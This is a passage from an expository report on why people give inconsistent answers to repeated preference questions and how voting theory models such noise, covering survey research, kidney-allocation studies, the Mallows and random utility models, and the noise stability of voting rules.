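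Contradiction rates average over all the pairs in a list, whether the two candidates were ranked first and second or fifth and sixth, so they can't show whether mistakes are more common near the bottom. A study that asked people for the same full ranking twice and compared the two at each place would give a better answer. This matters most for rules like veto, which counts only last places, and not at all for plurality, which counts only first places.

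## When an answer changes, is it chance, a change of mind or the lack of an opinion?

The number of changed answers does not show why people changed them, and survey researchers have argued about the cause since the 1960s. Their explanations differ on whether people have settled preferences that they sometimes report with error, which matters for models of voting.

### Five explanations

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse argued that many people's answers change because they have no real opinion, even on issues that politicians have fought over for years, and politely pick one of the interviewer's options more or less at random. Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that most people do have stable opinions and that the questions are at fault, because even someone with a clear view may fit it to a survey's vague wording differently each time.

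A flip rate of 23% is consistent with both Achen's theory, if everyone errs 13% of the time, and Converse's, if some people never err and the rest answer at random.

Zaller and Feldman think both theories are inadequate. Converse's later work allowed opinions to be more or less "crystallized", but nobody has said how to measure crystallization except by how stable the answers are. Measurement error accounts for half or more of the variation in typical answers, and Zaller and Feldman complain that the term is little more than another name for "unexplained variance". They propose instead that most people have reasons for both sides of an issue and answer based on whichever come to mind.

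The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference while answering, so the method of asking helps shape that preference. Jenke and King add a fifth explanation, which they call intrinsic human stochasticity. They think some randomness is built into human decisions and would remain even if people knew their own preferences and the questions were perfect.

| Explanation | What people bring to the question | What should steady their answers | Who should waver most |
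| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No opinion | Nothing relevant | Forming an opinion | People who know little about the issue |
| Poor measurement | A fixed opinion | Clearer questions, or an average of several | Everyone about equally |
| Sampled considerations | Reasons for both sides | The same reasons coming to mind each time | People whose reasons are evenly balanced |
| Constructed preference | General values but no ready answer | Asking in exactly the same way | People facing unfamiliar choices |
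| Chance inside the person | A preference or a belief | Time and attention, but only partly | People who are rushed or distracted |

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same person. Nobody has an opinion about an invented candidate before reading the description, so everyone in Jenke and King's main experiments had to construct an answer on the spot. The 23% flip rate in those experiments therefore doesn't measure how many people lack opinions about real issues.

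### Who wavers over political issues

In 2008 Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder defended the idea that measurement error hides stable opinions. They averaged each person's answers to several questions on the same broad subject and found the averages much more stable than the single answers. Freeder, Lenz and Turney, in *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”*, object that averaging reduces random variation from any source. An average of ten answers will also be steadier than a single answer if the opinion itself fluctuates around some middle point.

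Freeder, Lenz and Turney looked at whose answers change. If vague questions are the cause, people who understand politics should change their answers about as much as everyone else. Earlier tests of this kind used general political knowledge and produced mixed results. They used a narrower measure, which was whether people could, in both interviews, correctly place the two parties or candidates relative to each other on the issue in question.

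Freeder, Lenz and Turney's main example is an American panel that asked the same people in 1972 and 1976 about taxes on the rich, guaranteed jobs, health insurance and aid to minorities. A correlation of 1 between the two years would mean that everybody kept the same position relative to others, and 0 would mean that the first answers did not help predict the second. Averaging each person's answers to all four questions, instead of using just one, raised the correlation from 0.43 to 0.61. But the correlation was 0.88 among people who placed the candidates correctly on all four issues and 0.36 among those who placed them correctly on none. Across six such comparisons in American and British panels, the average correlations for these two groups were 0.82 and 0.34. The researchers conclude that only about 20% to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues.

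This is good evidence that vague questions are not the main cause of changing answers, since everyone answered the same questions. It is weaker evidence for Converse's explanation. The interviews were usually years apart, so some people may have had an opinion and changed it. People who could not place the parties still had fairly stable views on abortion. And people may learn the parties' positions on an issue because they care about it, so the knowledge may not be what makes their answers stable, as the three researchers acknowledge.

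### Whatever comes to mind

Zaller and Feldman base their theory on three assumptions. Most people have reasons, called considerations, for favouring each side of most issues. They answer a question by averaging the considerations that come to mind at that moment. Which ones come to mind depends partly on chance, but those they have thought about recently are more likely to.

Suppose that 80% of a person's considerations favour more public spending and 20% favour less. If she answers from the first one she thinks of, she will support more spending 80% of the time, and if asked twice she will change her answer 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%, of the time. If she thinks of three and goes with the majority, she will support it about 90% of the time and change her answer 19% of the time. With five, she will change it 11% of the time. So people who have thought more about an issue should give steadier answers,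 even if they are just as divided. A person whose considerations are evenly balanced will change her answer half the time, like someone with no opinion who picks at random.

To test the theory, Zaller and Feldman used a survey of 457 people in May 1987, 360 of whom were interviewed again in June. Respondents answered questions about guaranteed jobs, government services and aid to black Americans, and talked about each issue in their own words. A random half talked before answering and the other half afterwards. On each issue, about three quarters of those who talked first showed some sign of conflict, compared with between a third and a half of those who explained an answer they had just given.

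People whose remarks over the two interviews were evenly split gave the same answer both times in 50% to 63% of cases, close to a coin toss. Those whose remarks all pointed one way did so in 73% to 96%. The theory predicts this difference, but if it were a complete explanation, people with one-sided remarks would never change their answers. Zaller and Feldman attribute this to errors in classifying the remarks, since the researchers who did so disagreed on 10% to 15% of them. Another possibility is that chance affects answers even when people have only one set of reasons.

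How conflicted people seemed within a single interview barely predicted whether they would change their answer in a later one. The conflict showed up only between interviews. In May, one teacher emphatically wanted more government spending because the schools were in crisis. In June, the same teacher wanted spending cut because government had grown too big, and did not mention schools. Someone like this can feel sure of each answer, so it is risky to treat a voter's confidence as a sign that their vote is stable.

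The same mechanism can produce systematic shifts when a headline or a questionnaire brings the same consideration to everybody's mind, because people who are divided then move together. In 1986 a *New York Times* poll found that 37% of black Americans approved of President Reagan, and a *Washington Post* poll soon afterwards found 23%. The *Post* had used black interviewers, who told people that the study was about the attitudes of black Americans, and this probably made many of them think of similar considerations. Zaller and Feldman also cite experiments by Roger Tourangeau and colleagues, in which earlier questions moved the answers of people with mixed feelings about an issue that mattered to them by 19 percentage points on average, but did not move other people's answers.

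### Better wording and identical prompts

If bad questions make people change their answers, better ones should reduce the flip rate. Jenke and King took four questions from the American National Election Survey that its designers had improved in 2008, for example by labelling the answers or splitting up a question that asked two things at once. For each question, a random half of the sample answered the old version twice and the other half answered the new version twice. The flip rate was slightly higher with the new wording for two questions and somewhat lower for the other two, and all four differences could have been due to chance.

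These experiments had only about 55 people per version, so they could have missed even a 15-point difference. They show that better wording doesn't remove most flips, but it could still remove some. Jenke and King raised the flip rate with a deliberately bad question, "Which candidate do you not dislike the most?", but another confusing wording made no difference.

Jenke and King also tested whether people flip because they have different considerations in mind each time they are asked. If so, prompting them to think of the same consideration both times should make their answers steadier. They divided 1,037 people into five groups. Just before answering each time, four groups read a prompt suggesting that a candidate's age, personal qualities, race or gender matters. The age prompt, for instance, quoted a politician from each party on the importance of young leaders. The fifth group read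 no prompt.

The prompts did not measurably change the flip rate, but they seemed to change the answers. In the first asking, the share choosing Candidate A was 11.3 points lower in the group with the age prompt than in the group without one. In the second asking, it was 10.8 points lower in the group with the gender prompt. This fits the distinction between systematic shifts and random error, since a group's answers can shift without its members answering more consistently.

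The experiment is a weaker test of Zaller and Feldman's theory than it looks, though. The prompts were supposed to push people the same way both times, but they did not. The effect of the age prompt had almost vanished the second time people were asked, and the gender prompt had no detectable effect the first time. Two of the eight comparisons showed clear effects, which could be partly luck. Even if a prompt brought the same consideration to mind both times, the others that came to mind could still vary by chance.

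### Choosing when the odds are known

Jenke and King's most direct evidence that chance within a person affects their answers comes from experiments that rule out most other explanations. They told people how likely it was that one candidate was better for them, so there was nothing to remember, interpret or look up. In one survey, 215 people voted for four offices. For each office, participants read that Candidate A had a 75% chance of being the better choice for them and for the country. They knew nothing else about the candidates or the offices.

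There are several ways to turn such a belief into a vote. Let π be the probability that A is better.

- A voter who maximises expected utility always picks A if π is above 0.5.
- In a random utility model, a random amount is added to π before each choice, and the voter picks A if the total is above 0.5. The random amount stands for anything that varies between occasions, such as mood or uncertainty.
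- Under probability matching, the voter picks A with probability π, so someone who believes that A has a 75% chance of being better votes for A 75% of the time.

Probability matching picks the better candidate less often than always voting for the one more likely to be better. If π is 0.7, always voting for A picks the better candidate 70% of the time. A matcher votes for A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and so picks the better candidate 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, of the time. Even so, experimenters have often observed matching in people and in other animals, including pigeons, fish and bees.

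In the survey with four offices, 45% of people did not vote consistently. Jenke and King counted people as consistent if they always chose the better candidate or always the worse one. Across eight surveys, the inconsistent share ranged from 45% to 66% and averaged 50.5%. It stayed high when B was the better candidate, and when the survey first quizzed people on the instructions and corrected their wrong answers.

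If everybody matched probabilities, the chance of casting four identical votes would be 0.75⁴ + 0.25⁴, or 32%, and 68% of people would be inconsistent. The 45% in the first survey is what you would expect if about two thirds of people matched and the rest chose consistently. But other mixtures would fit too, and you cannot tell matching from random utility by the choices alone. If the random amount in a random utility model is equally likely to take any value between −0.5 and 0.5, the voter picks A with probability π, just as a matcher would. Jenke and King argue that stating the odds should shrink the random amount almost to nothing, so any remaining inconsistency must come from the act of choosing.

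The surveys show that many people do not always pick the likelier candidate, but this does not establish that they choose by chance. Someone who votes A, A, A, B may have reasoned that one office in four will have a better Candidate B, and might vote the same way if asked again. Another of the eight surveys gave no odds and asked people to divide ten votes between two described candidates. A person who splits them six to four may be reporting a mild preference. The two surveys that asked the question twice come closest to measuring flips, but they swapped the candidates' odds the second time, so anyone who missed the swap and picked A again chose inconsistently without any randomness.

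### Randomising on purpose

Some people may also deliberately choose at random. The economists Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva reported in 2017 that most participants in an experiment on risky choices gave different answers to the same question even when they knew it would be repeated several times in a row. Neither forgetting nor a change of mind between questions can explain that.

A person might have good reason to vary their answers. Someone who likes two options equally loses nothing by alternating between them, and someone who can't decide may prefer to spread their choices rather than always pick the same one. If Nora ranks B and C equally and tosses a coin each time she fills in a ballot, she may put B above C on one ballot and C above B on the next without making an error. A noise model that starts from a strict ranking would treat one of those ballots as a mistake.

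Deliberate randomising does not explain why people flip more when they are in a hurry or worried about money. Jenke and King also asked people whether unrelated thoughts had crossed their mind while they were looking at the previous screen. About 26% said yes, and their flip rate was 10 points higher than the others'. At most 5% of the stray thoughts had anything to do with the choice of candidate, so they probably caused flips by distracting people rather than by suggesting an answer.

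Eye movements are another sign of variation that people do not choose. Jenke and King used webcams to track where 609 people looked on the screen each time they saw the same two candidates. The distance between the two gaze paths averaged 653 pixels, measured as the shortest leash that would let a person walk one path from start to finish while a dog walked the other.

Some of this was error in the equipment. To estimate how much, the researchers filmed one respondent and played the film to the eye tracker twice, so the eye movements were identical both times. The distance was still 258 pixels, which suggests that about 60% of the average distance came from the respondents themselves. Respondents whose eye paths differed more were more likely to flip. This doesn't establish that the eye movements caused the flips, since people who are unsure may both look around more and flip more.

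Jenke and King have good evidence that answers flip for reasons besides bad questions, but "intrinsic" may be too strong a word for all of the remaining flips. People may be more or less hurried, worried or distracted in an election than in an online survey. Zaller and Feldman's complaint that "measurement error" is a name for variance nobody has explained partly applies here too.

### Who should get the kidney?

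In all these surveys, a wrong answer has no consequences for the respondent. Two studies asked a more serious, though still hypothetical, question about which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The researchers wanted to know whether people's moral judgements are steady enough to guide automated systems that help with such decisions. Designers of these systems usually survey people only once.

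Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, invited people to ten sessions over two weeks. In each session, participants chose between the patients in 60 pairs. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled. Three of these were meant to be easy and three controversial, meaning that participants would disagree with one another. In one controversial pair, Patient A would gain ten years of life, had one elderly dependant and had waited five years. Patient B would gain twenty years, had no dependants, had waited three years and was obese. Participants chose A 53% of the time.

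Boerstler and colleagues analysed 19 participants in one study and 52 in another, after excluding people who answered fewer than 300 questions. People gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on the easy pairs, but about 10% to 18% of answers on controversial pairs differed from the person's usual one.

Those figures are not flip rates, because they compare each answer with the person's most common answer instead of comparing two answers with each other. If m is the average share of unusual answers and s is the standard deviation of that share, a measure of how much it varies between people, then

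average flip rate = 2(m − m² − s²).

For the three controversial pairs in the larger study, this gives about 17% to 20%, slightly below Jenke and King's 23% for invented candidates. People changed their answers about as often even though the questions were about life and death and the gap between answers was usually days instead of minutes.

Asking the same question up to twenty times also shows how errors are spread across people, which asking it twice cannot do. For the least stable pair, 20 people gave the same answer every time, 4 split their answers almost evenly, and the rest fell in between. If everybody had the same 14% chance of giving an unusual answer, only about 5% of people would be perfectly steady over twenty askings, and about 22% over ten. The actual share was more than a third. A mix of only steady people and people who choose at random doesn't fit either, because many people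 gave their usual answer 70% to 90% of the time. The steady people also varied from pair to pair, and only 5 of the 52 were perfectly steady on all six.

Careless clicking can't account for much of this. In the larger study, a message asked people to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. People also took longer over their unusual answers than their usual ones, about 14 seconds against 9 for the pair described above. Jenke and King found the most flips among people who hurried, but the results are compatible because a slow answer can be a sign of a hard choice.

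Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature and added up the weights to score each patient. Answers on controversial pairs were less stable when the two patients' scores were close. The researchers recognise that a person who is indifferent between two patients could pick either one without being inconsistent.

### Noise or a changed view?

To look for real changes of view, Boerstler and colleagues trained a computer model on each person's answers to all 60 pairs in a session. They then compared what the models from different sessions predicted the person would choose for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs, not much more than the 73.4% for models of different people.

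Sixty answers are too few to learn anyone's judgement perfectly, so the researchers also modelled an imaginary participant who followed one fixed rule without error, choosing whoever had waited longer, then whoever had more dependants, and so on. Models of this participant agreed 88.6% of the time, compared with 79.6% for real participants. Boerstler and colleagues take the gap as evidence that real people change how they decide. But a person with fixed priorities who made some random errors would also fall short of 88.6%, so the gap could come from either noise or a changed view.

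Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with more people and a better way of telling chance from a change of mind. The 404 participants they analysed had completed three to five sessions, on average about two days apart. Each session had 60 pairs, including six that appeared twice in every session. People departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. The rate was lowest when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient and higher when the advantages were balanced.

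The study separates noise from change by comparing sessions held different numbers of days apart. If a person's priorities are fixed and the errors are random, models from two sessions should disagree equally often whether the sessions are two days or eight days apart. If priorities drift, the disagreement should grow with the gap. It did grow, but the correlation between the gap and agreement was weak (−0.12).

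Keswani and colleagues then divided participants by whether their answers to repeated pairs were steady and whether the models of their decisions were steady:

| | Steady models | Changing models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steady answers | 147 people | 49 people |
| Changing answers | 55 people | 153 people |

The 55 people whose answers changed but whose models stayed steady look most like the voters in a noise model, who apply fixed priorities with some error. The people with steady answers tended to rely more and more over time on the features they thought most important. The 153 people whose answers and models both changed used the most features and weighted them differently from one session to the next.

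Part of the evidence on this last group is weaker than it appears. Keswani and colleagues report that the total change in weights rose strongly over the sessions, but this is a running total, so it can only rise. Random errors would also make the estimated weights vary even if a person's priorities stayed the same. A better test is whether a model trained on one session gets worse at predicting later ones as time passes. Constant random error would make its predictions poor but no worse with time. For these 153 people, the predictions got worse in three of four tests, which suggests that some of them had changed how they decided, although growing fatigue could produce the same pattern by making later answers more random.

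Neither study can show whether a change was an improvement. People who come to rely on two features instead of six may have worked out what matters to them, or they may be tired of reading. Keswani and colleagues note that only the first kind of change should count, and that choices alone don't show which kind occurred. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions and 132 completed all five, and those who dropped out may have been less steady in their answers. Participants were members of the public, who needed no medical training, and they chose between imaginary patients.

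Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people for their reasons as well as their choices. That would help explain a changed answer from someone who has learned a new fact, like Nora after she heard about the expense claims. It might not help with Zaller and Feldman's teacher, who gave a sincere and sensible reason for wanting more spending in May and another for wanting less in June.

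## How is noise written into a mathematical model of voting?

To model voters like Zaller and Feldman's teacher mathematically, a theorist needs a noise model, which is a rule that gives the probability of each reported ranking, given a starting ranking. Some theorists assume that one ranking of the candidates is correct and treat every ballot as an imperfect attempt to perceive it. Others start from each voter's own ranking and assume that the reported ranking can randomly differ from it.

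The same formulas apply whether one ranking is correct for everyone or each voter has their own. When two voters disagree, at least one has made a mistake if a single ranking is correct, but both may have reported perfectly if each has their own.

### One correct ranking

The idea of a correct ranking is the older of the two. *Optimal Group Decisions* (Young, 1994) traces it to Condorcet, who thought that governments exist to make decisions in society's interest and that voting is a way to find those decisions.

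Suppose 100 people choose between options a and b. Each picks the better option 60% of the time, independently of the others, and the vote is 55 to 45 for a. If a is better, 55 people were right and 45 were wrong, and the probability of this is proportional to 0.6⁵⁵ × 0.4⁴⁵. If b is better, the probability is proportional to 0.6⁴⁵ × 0.4⁵⁵. The votes are therefore (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58, times as probable if a is better. Choosing the answer that makes the observed votes most probable is called maximum likelihood estimation. With two options and equally reliable voters who are right more than half the time, it always picks the majority's choice.

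A model that treats votes as noisy judgments of a correct answer gives more weight to more reliable voters. In Young's example, two members of a central bank's committee have judged inflation correctly 90% of the time and three others 60% of the time. The best rule weights each vote by the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the member's chance of being right, so each of the two better judges gets about 5.4 times the weight of each of the other three. This makes sense for a forecast but is harder to defend for an election, where young people's votes would count for less because they change their reported preferences more often than older people do.

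With three options, majorities can form a cycle, and Condorcet wanted to know what to conclude when they do. Young retells Condorcet's example with 60 voters who compare three policies for reducing crime: more police (a), longer prison sentences (b) and training for ex-convicts (c). Of the 60, 33 prefer a to b and the other 27 prefer b to a. Against c, policy b has 42 supporters, and 35 voters prefer c to a. The model assumes that each voter judges each pair correctly with probability p, independently of other voters and of their own judgements on the other pairs. The number of pairwise votes that agree with a ranking then determines how probable the observed votes are if that ranking is correct. For b over c over a, that number is 42 + 35 + 27 = 104 of 180, so the probability is proportional to p¹⁰⁴(1 − p)⁷⁶.

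| Ranking | b, c, a | a, b, c | b, a, c | c, a, b | c, b, a | a, c, b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Votes that agree | 104 | 100 | 94 | 86 | 80 | 76 |

If p is 60%, the votes are about five times as probable under the ranking b, c, a as under the next most likely ranking. With three options, the method amounts to ignoring the narrowest majority in the cycle, here a's win over b.

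Condorcet seems to have become confused about four or more options. The general answer came two centuries later, when Young showed in the 1980s that the most likely ranking is the one that agrees with the most pairwise votes. Choosing this ranking is called the Kemeny rule, after John Kemeny, who had already proposed it.

Young (1988) points out in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* that the most likely ranking does not always start with the option most likely to be best. In another of Condorcet's examples, with 81 voters, Peter beats Paul by 41 to 40 and Jack by 60 to 21, while Paul beats Jack by 69 to 12. Peter is the Condorcet winner, but Paul wins under the Borda rule, which Condorcet thought absurd. Under Condorcet's own assumptions, with all six rankings equally likely beforehand, each man's probability of being best is the sum of the probabilities of the rankings that put him first. Peter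 is more likely to be best if voters are right on at least 52% of comparisons. If they are right on only 51%, Paul is more likely to be best, because each vote then carries so little information that his much larger win over Jack outweighs Peter's one-vote lead.

The assumption that there is a correct answer suits groups that share a goal but disagree about how to reach it, such as a jury or a company's directors, better than it suits most elections. The 21 voters at the start of this report split 13 to 8 on every pair of candidates, so the Kemeny rule ranks the candidates C, B, A. But if all 21 were trying to perceive the same ranking and each got a pair right 87% of the time, about 18 should agree on each pair. Voters who split 13 to 8 either judge a common question poorly or, more plausibly, want different things.

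### From the rule to the noise

In *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2012) reversed Condorcet's procedure. They started from a familiar voting rule and asked whether any noise model would make it the maximum likelihood estimator.

Any rule that awards points by position, such as plurality, Borda or veto, picks the candidate most likely to be best under some model of noise. Suppose the probability that a ballot puts the best candidate in a given position is proportional to 2 raised to the number of points for that position. If ballots are independent, their probabilities multiply, so the exponents add up and the candidate with the most points is most likely to be best. For Borda with three candidates, a voter puts the best candidate first, second or last with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7.

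For plurality, the probabilities that a voter ranks the best candidate first, second or third are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. A voter who doesn't rank the best candidate first is therefore as likely to rank them last as second. Working backwards from the rule reveals this assumption, which is odd for people who make small slips.

Some rules fit no noise model of this kind. If the same outcome is the most likely one given each of two groups of ballots, it must also be the most likely given the combined ballots. Instant runoff breaks this requirement. For example, if six ballots rank b, a, c, four rank a, b, c and three rank c, a, b, then c is eliminated first and a beats b by 7 to 6. Swapping b and c on these ballots gives another 13 ballots on which a also wins. When all 26 are counted together, a has 8 first places and b and c have 9 each, so a is eliminated first.

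No noise model can make instant runoff the best estimator of the winner. But Conitzer and Sandholm found one that makes it the best estimator of the full ranking, which instant runoff produces by placing candidates in reverse order of elimination. The Bucklin rule counts first places, then adds second places and so on until a candidate has a majority. No noise model can make it the best estimator of either the winner or the full ranking.

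These results depend on the ballots being independent once the correct outcome is fixed. Without that assumption, every voting rule is a maximum likelihood estimator for some noise model, because one can write a model in which the profiles where the rule picks the wrong outcome never occur. The approach then cannot favour one rule over another. Even with independence, maximum likelihood estimation has no guaranteed protection when someone corrupts a fixed share of the votes arbitrarily, as a large group of colluding voters might (*Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics*, 2021).

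### How many votes reveal the truth

In *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?*, Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015) asked how many ballots a voting rule needs to recover the correct ranking. They used Condorcet's noise model, in which a voter judges each pair of alternatives separately. Those judgments can form a cycle, which is not a ranking, so they changed the model to have the voter start again whenever that happens.

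Some voting rules return the majority ranking whenever the pairwise majorities form one. For all such rules, including Kemeny's, the number of ballots needed to recover the true order grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, and no rule can do fundamentally better. If each voter orders neighbouring candidates correctly 87% of the time, eleven ballots recover the complete order of ten candidates at least 98% of the time.

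Plurality, which ranks candidates by their number of first-place votes, needs exponentially more ballots to get the whole order right as the number of candidates grows. With the same ten candidates, it needs a minimum of nearly a million ballots for a 75% chance of doing so. The ninth-best candidate comes first on only about one ballot in 4.6 million, so first-place votes rarely distinguish the ninth from the tenth.

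Most elections need only a winner, and plurality does far better at that task because the best candidate gets about 85% of first places in this model. The gap between the rules appears when the lower part of the ranking matters.

### The Mallows model

Theorists who study voting paradoxes usually add noise to each voter's own ranking, as Xia does and as Flanigan and colleagues do. If Nora starts from C, B, A and a neighbour starts from A, C, B, each reports their own starting ranking or one near it. There is no correct ranking to recover. The theorists study how the noisy profile behaves compared with the original.

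The standard noise model is the Mallows model, which the statistician Colin Mallows published in 1957. It uses the Kendall tau distance, which is the number of pairs of candidates that a report and the starting ranking put in different orders. This is also the fewest swaps of neighbours needed to turn one ranking into the other. The probability of a report at distance d is proportional to φᵈ, where φ (phi) is a number between 0 and 1, so each additional pair in the wrong order multiplies the probability by φ. If φ is 0, people always report their starting ranking, and if φ is 1, all rankings are equally likely.

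Here is the model for a voter who starts from A, B, C, with φ = 0.15:

| Report | Pairs in the wrong order | Weight | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | 0 | 1 | 74.2% |
| B, A, C | 1 | 0.15 | 11.1% |
| A, C, B | 1 | 0.15 | 11.1% |
| B, C, A | 2 | 0.0225 | 1.7% |
| C, A, B | 2 | 0.0225 | 1.7% |
| C, B, A | 3 | 0.0034 | 0.25% |

The weights add up to 1.348, and dividing each one by that total gives its probability.

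How often does this voter put B above A? Pair each ranking that has A above B with the ranking that results from swapping the two. Because A and B are neighbours in the starting ranking, the swap puts exactly one more pair in the wrong order, so it multiplies the probability by φ. The chances of "A above B" and "B above A" are therefore in the ratio 1 to φ, and the chance of a reversal is

φ / (1 + φ) = 0.15 / 1.15 = 13.0%.

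If the voter ranks the candidates twice with independent errors, the two reports disagree about A and B with probability 2 × 0.130 × 0.870, or 22.7%. This example uses φ = 0.15 because the result nearly matches the 23% flip rate that Jenke and King measured.

A and C, the top and bottom candidates, change places much less often. The last three rows of the table, which rank C above A, add up to 3.6%, so two reports disagree about A and C only about 7% of the time. In the repaired version of Condorcet's model, which is the same as the Mallows model with φ = (1 − p)/p, the voter initially gets A against C wrong 13% of the time, the same as A against B. But if A against C is the only mistake, the answers form a cycle and the voter starts again, so most errors about candidates far apart in the ranking never reach the ballot.

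With φ = 0.15, the chance of swapping a given pair of neighbours is 13.0% however many candidates there are, but longer lists have more pairs. A ranking of three candidates therefore survives intact 74% of the time, a ranking of five 54% and a ranking of ten 24%. A complete reversal of five candidates, which puts all ten pairs in the wrong order, happens about three times in a billion. Flanigan and colleagues regard this rarity as realistic, since small shocks seldom reverse a person's opinions.

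The match with the survey flip rate depends on the assumption that the survey's two candidates are next to each other in the voter's ranking. If they are instead a random pair from a ranking of three, the average flip rate at φ = 0.15 is about 17%, and φ has to be about 0.21 to give 23%. Survey experiments on pairs of candidates don't show which assumption is right.

If there is one correct ranking, φ can be estimated from the ballots of a single election by finding the ranking that fits them best and measuring how widely they scatter around it. But if voters have their own rankings, the scatter mixes real disagreement with error, and only repeated reports from the same people can separate the two.

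### Random utility models

The Mallows model uses only the order of the candidates, so it treats every pair of adjacent candidates as equally easy to confuse. But a voter may be almost indifferent between the top two candidates and detest the third. Random utility models allow for this by giving the voter a fixed score for each candidate. Each time the voter is asked, the model adds a random amount to each score, and the voter ranks the candidates by the totals.

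The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed an early version in the 1920s, with normally distributed random amounts. The other common version, named after Robin Plackett and Duncan Luce and also called the rank-ordered logit, uses a slightly lopsided distribution that simplifies the arithmetic. In this version, the voter fills the ranking one place at a time. Each candidate has a positive weight, and the chance that the voter picks them next is their weight divided by the total weight of the candidates not yet ranked.

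Suppose the weights are 100 for A, 90 for B and 5 for C. The voter puts B above A with probability 90/190, or 47%, and C above B with probability 5/95, or 5%. Two reports from this voter would disagree about A and B half the time, but about B and C only 10% of the time. The Mallows model cannot reproduce this with any value of φ, because it gives both pairs of neighbours the same flip rate. The kidney studies favour random utility on this point, since people's answers were less stable when the two patients' scores were close.

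The models also differ when the candidates are evenly spaced. If the scores are set so that voters reverse each pair of neighbours 13.0% of the time, as in the Mallows example, voters reverse the top and bottom candidates 3.6% of the time in the Mallows model, 2.2% in Plackett and Luce's and 1.2% in Thurstone's. Researchers who asked voters only about neighbouring candidates could not tell these models apart, although the rates for the top and bottom candidates differ by up to a factor of three.

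Xia's framework covers both the Mallows and the Plackett–Luce models, and allows voters' underlying preferences to be either rankings or scores. Xia defends the assumption of independent noise partly by noting that it is standard in psychology and economics, where researchers use random utility models, but that does not make voters' errors independent. Economists often use the random amounts in these models to represent differences in taste between people rather than one person's wavering, and the formula is the same either way.

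### How often noise changes the winner

These models describe a single voter's ballot, whereas the theory of noise stability concerns how often such errors change the result. *Social choice, computational complexity, Gaussian geometry, and Boolean functions* (O'Donnell, 2014) describes the simplest case, with two candidates and voters who are each equally likely to intend a vote for either. A faulty machine independently records each vote wrongly with probability e. The problem is to find the probability that the majority of recorded votes differs from the majority of intended votes.

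Write each vote as +1 or −1, so that a candidate's lead is the sum of the votes. An intended vote and its recorded version agree with probability 1 − e and disagree with probability e, which makes the correlation between them 1 − 2e. In a large electorate, the intended lead and the recorded lead are both normally distributed, with this same correlation. Two such quantities behave like the shadows that two arrows of equal length cast on a line drawn in a random direction, if the cosine of the angle between the arrows is the correlation. The shadows point opposite ways with a probability equal to the angle divided by π. So the chance that the errors change the winner is

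arccos(1 − 2e) / π.

For e = 0.13, this gives 23.5%. The figure happens to be close to the 23% flip rate, but it compares the intended result with one noisy version of it. If the same voters voted twice with independent errors, the correlation between the two leads would be (1 − 2e)², and the two results would differ about 32% of the time. In an evenly split electorate, the majority result is therefore less consistent than individual voters are.

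This happens because such an election is extremely close. If a million people vote by tossing a coin, the typical lead is about 1,000 votes, or a tenth of a percentage point. A 13% error rate shrinks a lead of 1,000 to about 740 on average, with random variation of about 670 votes either way, so the errors often reverse it. If the intended vote is 50.5% to 49.5%, the lead of 10,000 votes shrinks to about 7,400, but the random variation is still about 670, so the winner practically never changes. The 23.5% figure applies to near-ties and does not contradict the argument that independent errors cancel out in a large electorate.

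The effect of noise also depends on the voting rule. Mossel's *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) compares a dictatorship, a simple majority and a two-tier system that resembles the US Electoral College. In the two-tier system, equal-sized states each vote by majority, and the majority of states decides. The table uses Mossel's formulas for a large, evenly split electorate.

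| Error rate per vote | Dictator | Simple majority | Majority of states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1% | 6.4% | 16.3% |
| 13% | 13% | 23.5% | 32.2% |

When the error rate is small, the chance that errors change the result is proportional to the error rate under a dictator, to its square root under a simple majority and to its fourth root in the two-tier system. Gil Kalai, Itai Benjamini and Oded Schramm made a similar comparison after the disputed presidential election of 2000. Cipra (2000) reported in SIAM News that their analysis indicated a nationwide popular vote would be more stable against counting mistakes than the Electoral College.

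A dictatorship is the most stable rule that gives both candidates an equal chance, because only one person's error can change the result. O'Donnell calls this "somewhat disappointing" for anyone who cares about fairness. A natural response is to exclude rules that give any single voter much influence. A voter's influence is the probability that their ballot decides the election when everyone votes at random. In a majority vote among a million people, each voter's influence is about 1 in 1,250. *Noise stability of functions with low influences* (Mossel, O'Donnell and Oleszkiewicz, 2008) proves that among rules with low influence that treat the two candidates evenly, none is noticeably more stable than majority.

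Their proof replaces each vote of +1 or −1 with a normally distributed number. They show that this hardly changes how a voting rule behaves if no single voter matters much. The problem is then to divide a space of normally distributed points into two equal halves so that a small random movement seldom carries a point from one half to the other. Christer Borell had already shown that the best boundary is flat, which corresponds to adding up the votes and checking the sign, as majority rule does.

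Other rules can be far less stable. Kalai (2010), in *Noise sensitivity and chaos in social choice theory*, contrasts majority rule, whose outcome is stable when voters' preferences change slightly, with a class of rules he calls "completely chaotic". Mossel gives an extreme example, in which small groups vote by majority, their results go to larger groups that do the same, and so on up many levels. Even if the error rate falls towards zero as the electorate grows, the final result can be unrelated to the one the voters intended.

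Noise stability also gives the probability of a Condorcet cycle, even if no voter makes a mistake. If voters choose their rankings of A, B and C at random, someone who ranks A above B is less likely than usual to rank B above C, and the correlation between the two answers is −1/3. One pairwise vote is therefore a distorted copy of another, and the same formula gives the chance that the three majorities form a cycle, which is about 8.8% in a large electorate. Kalai used this connection to prove a version of Arrow's theorem.

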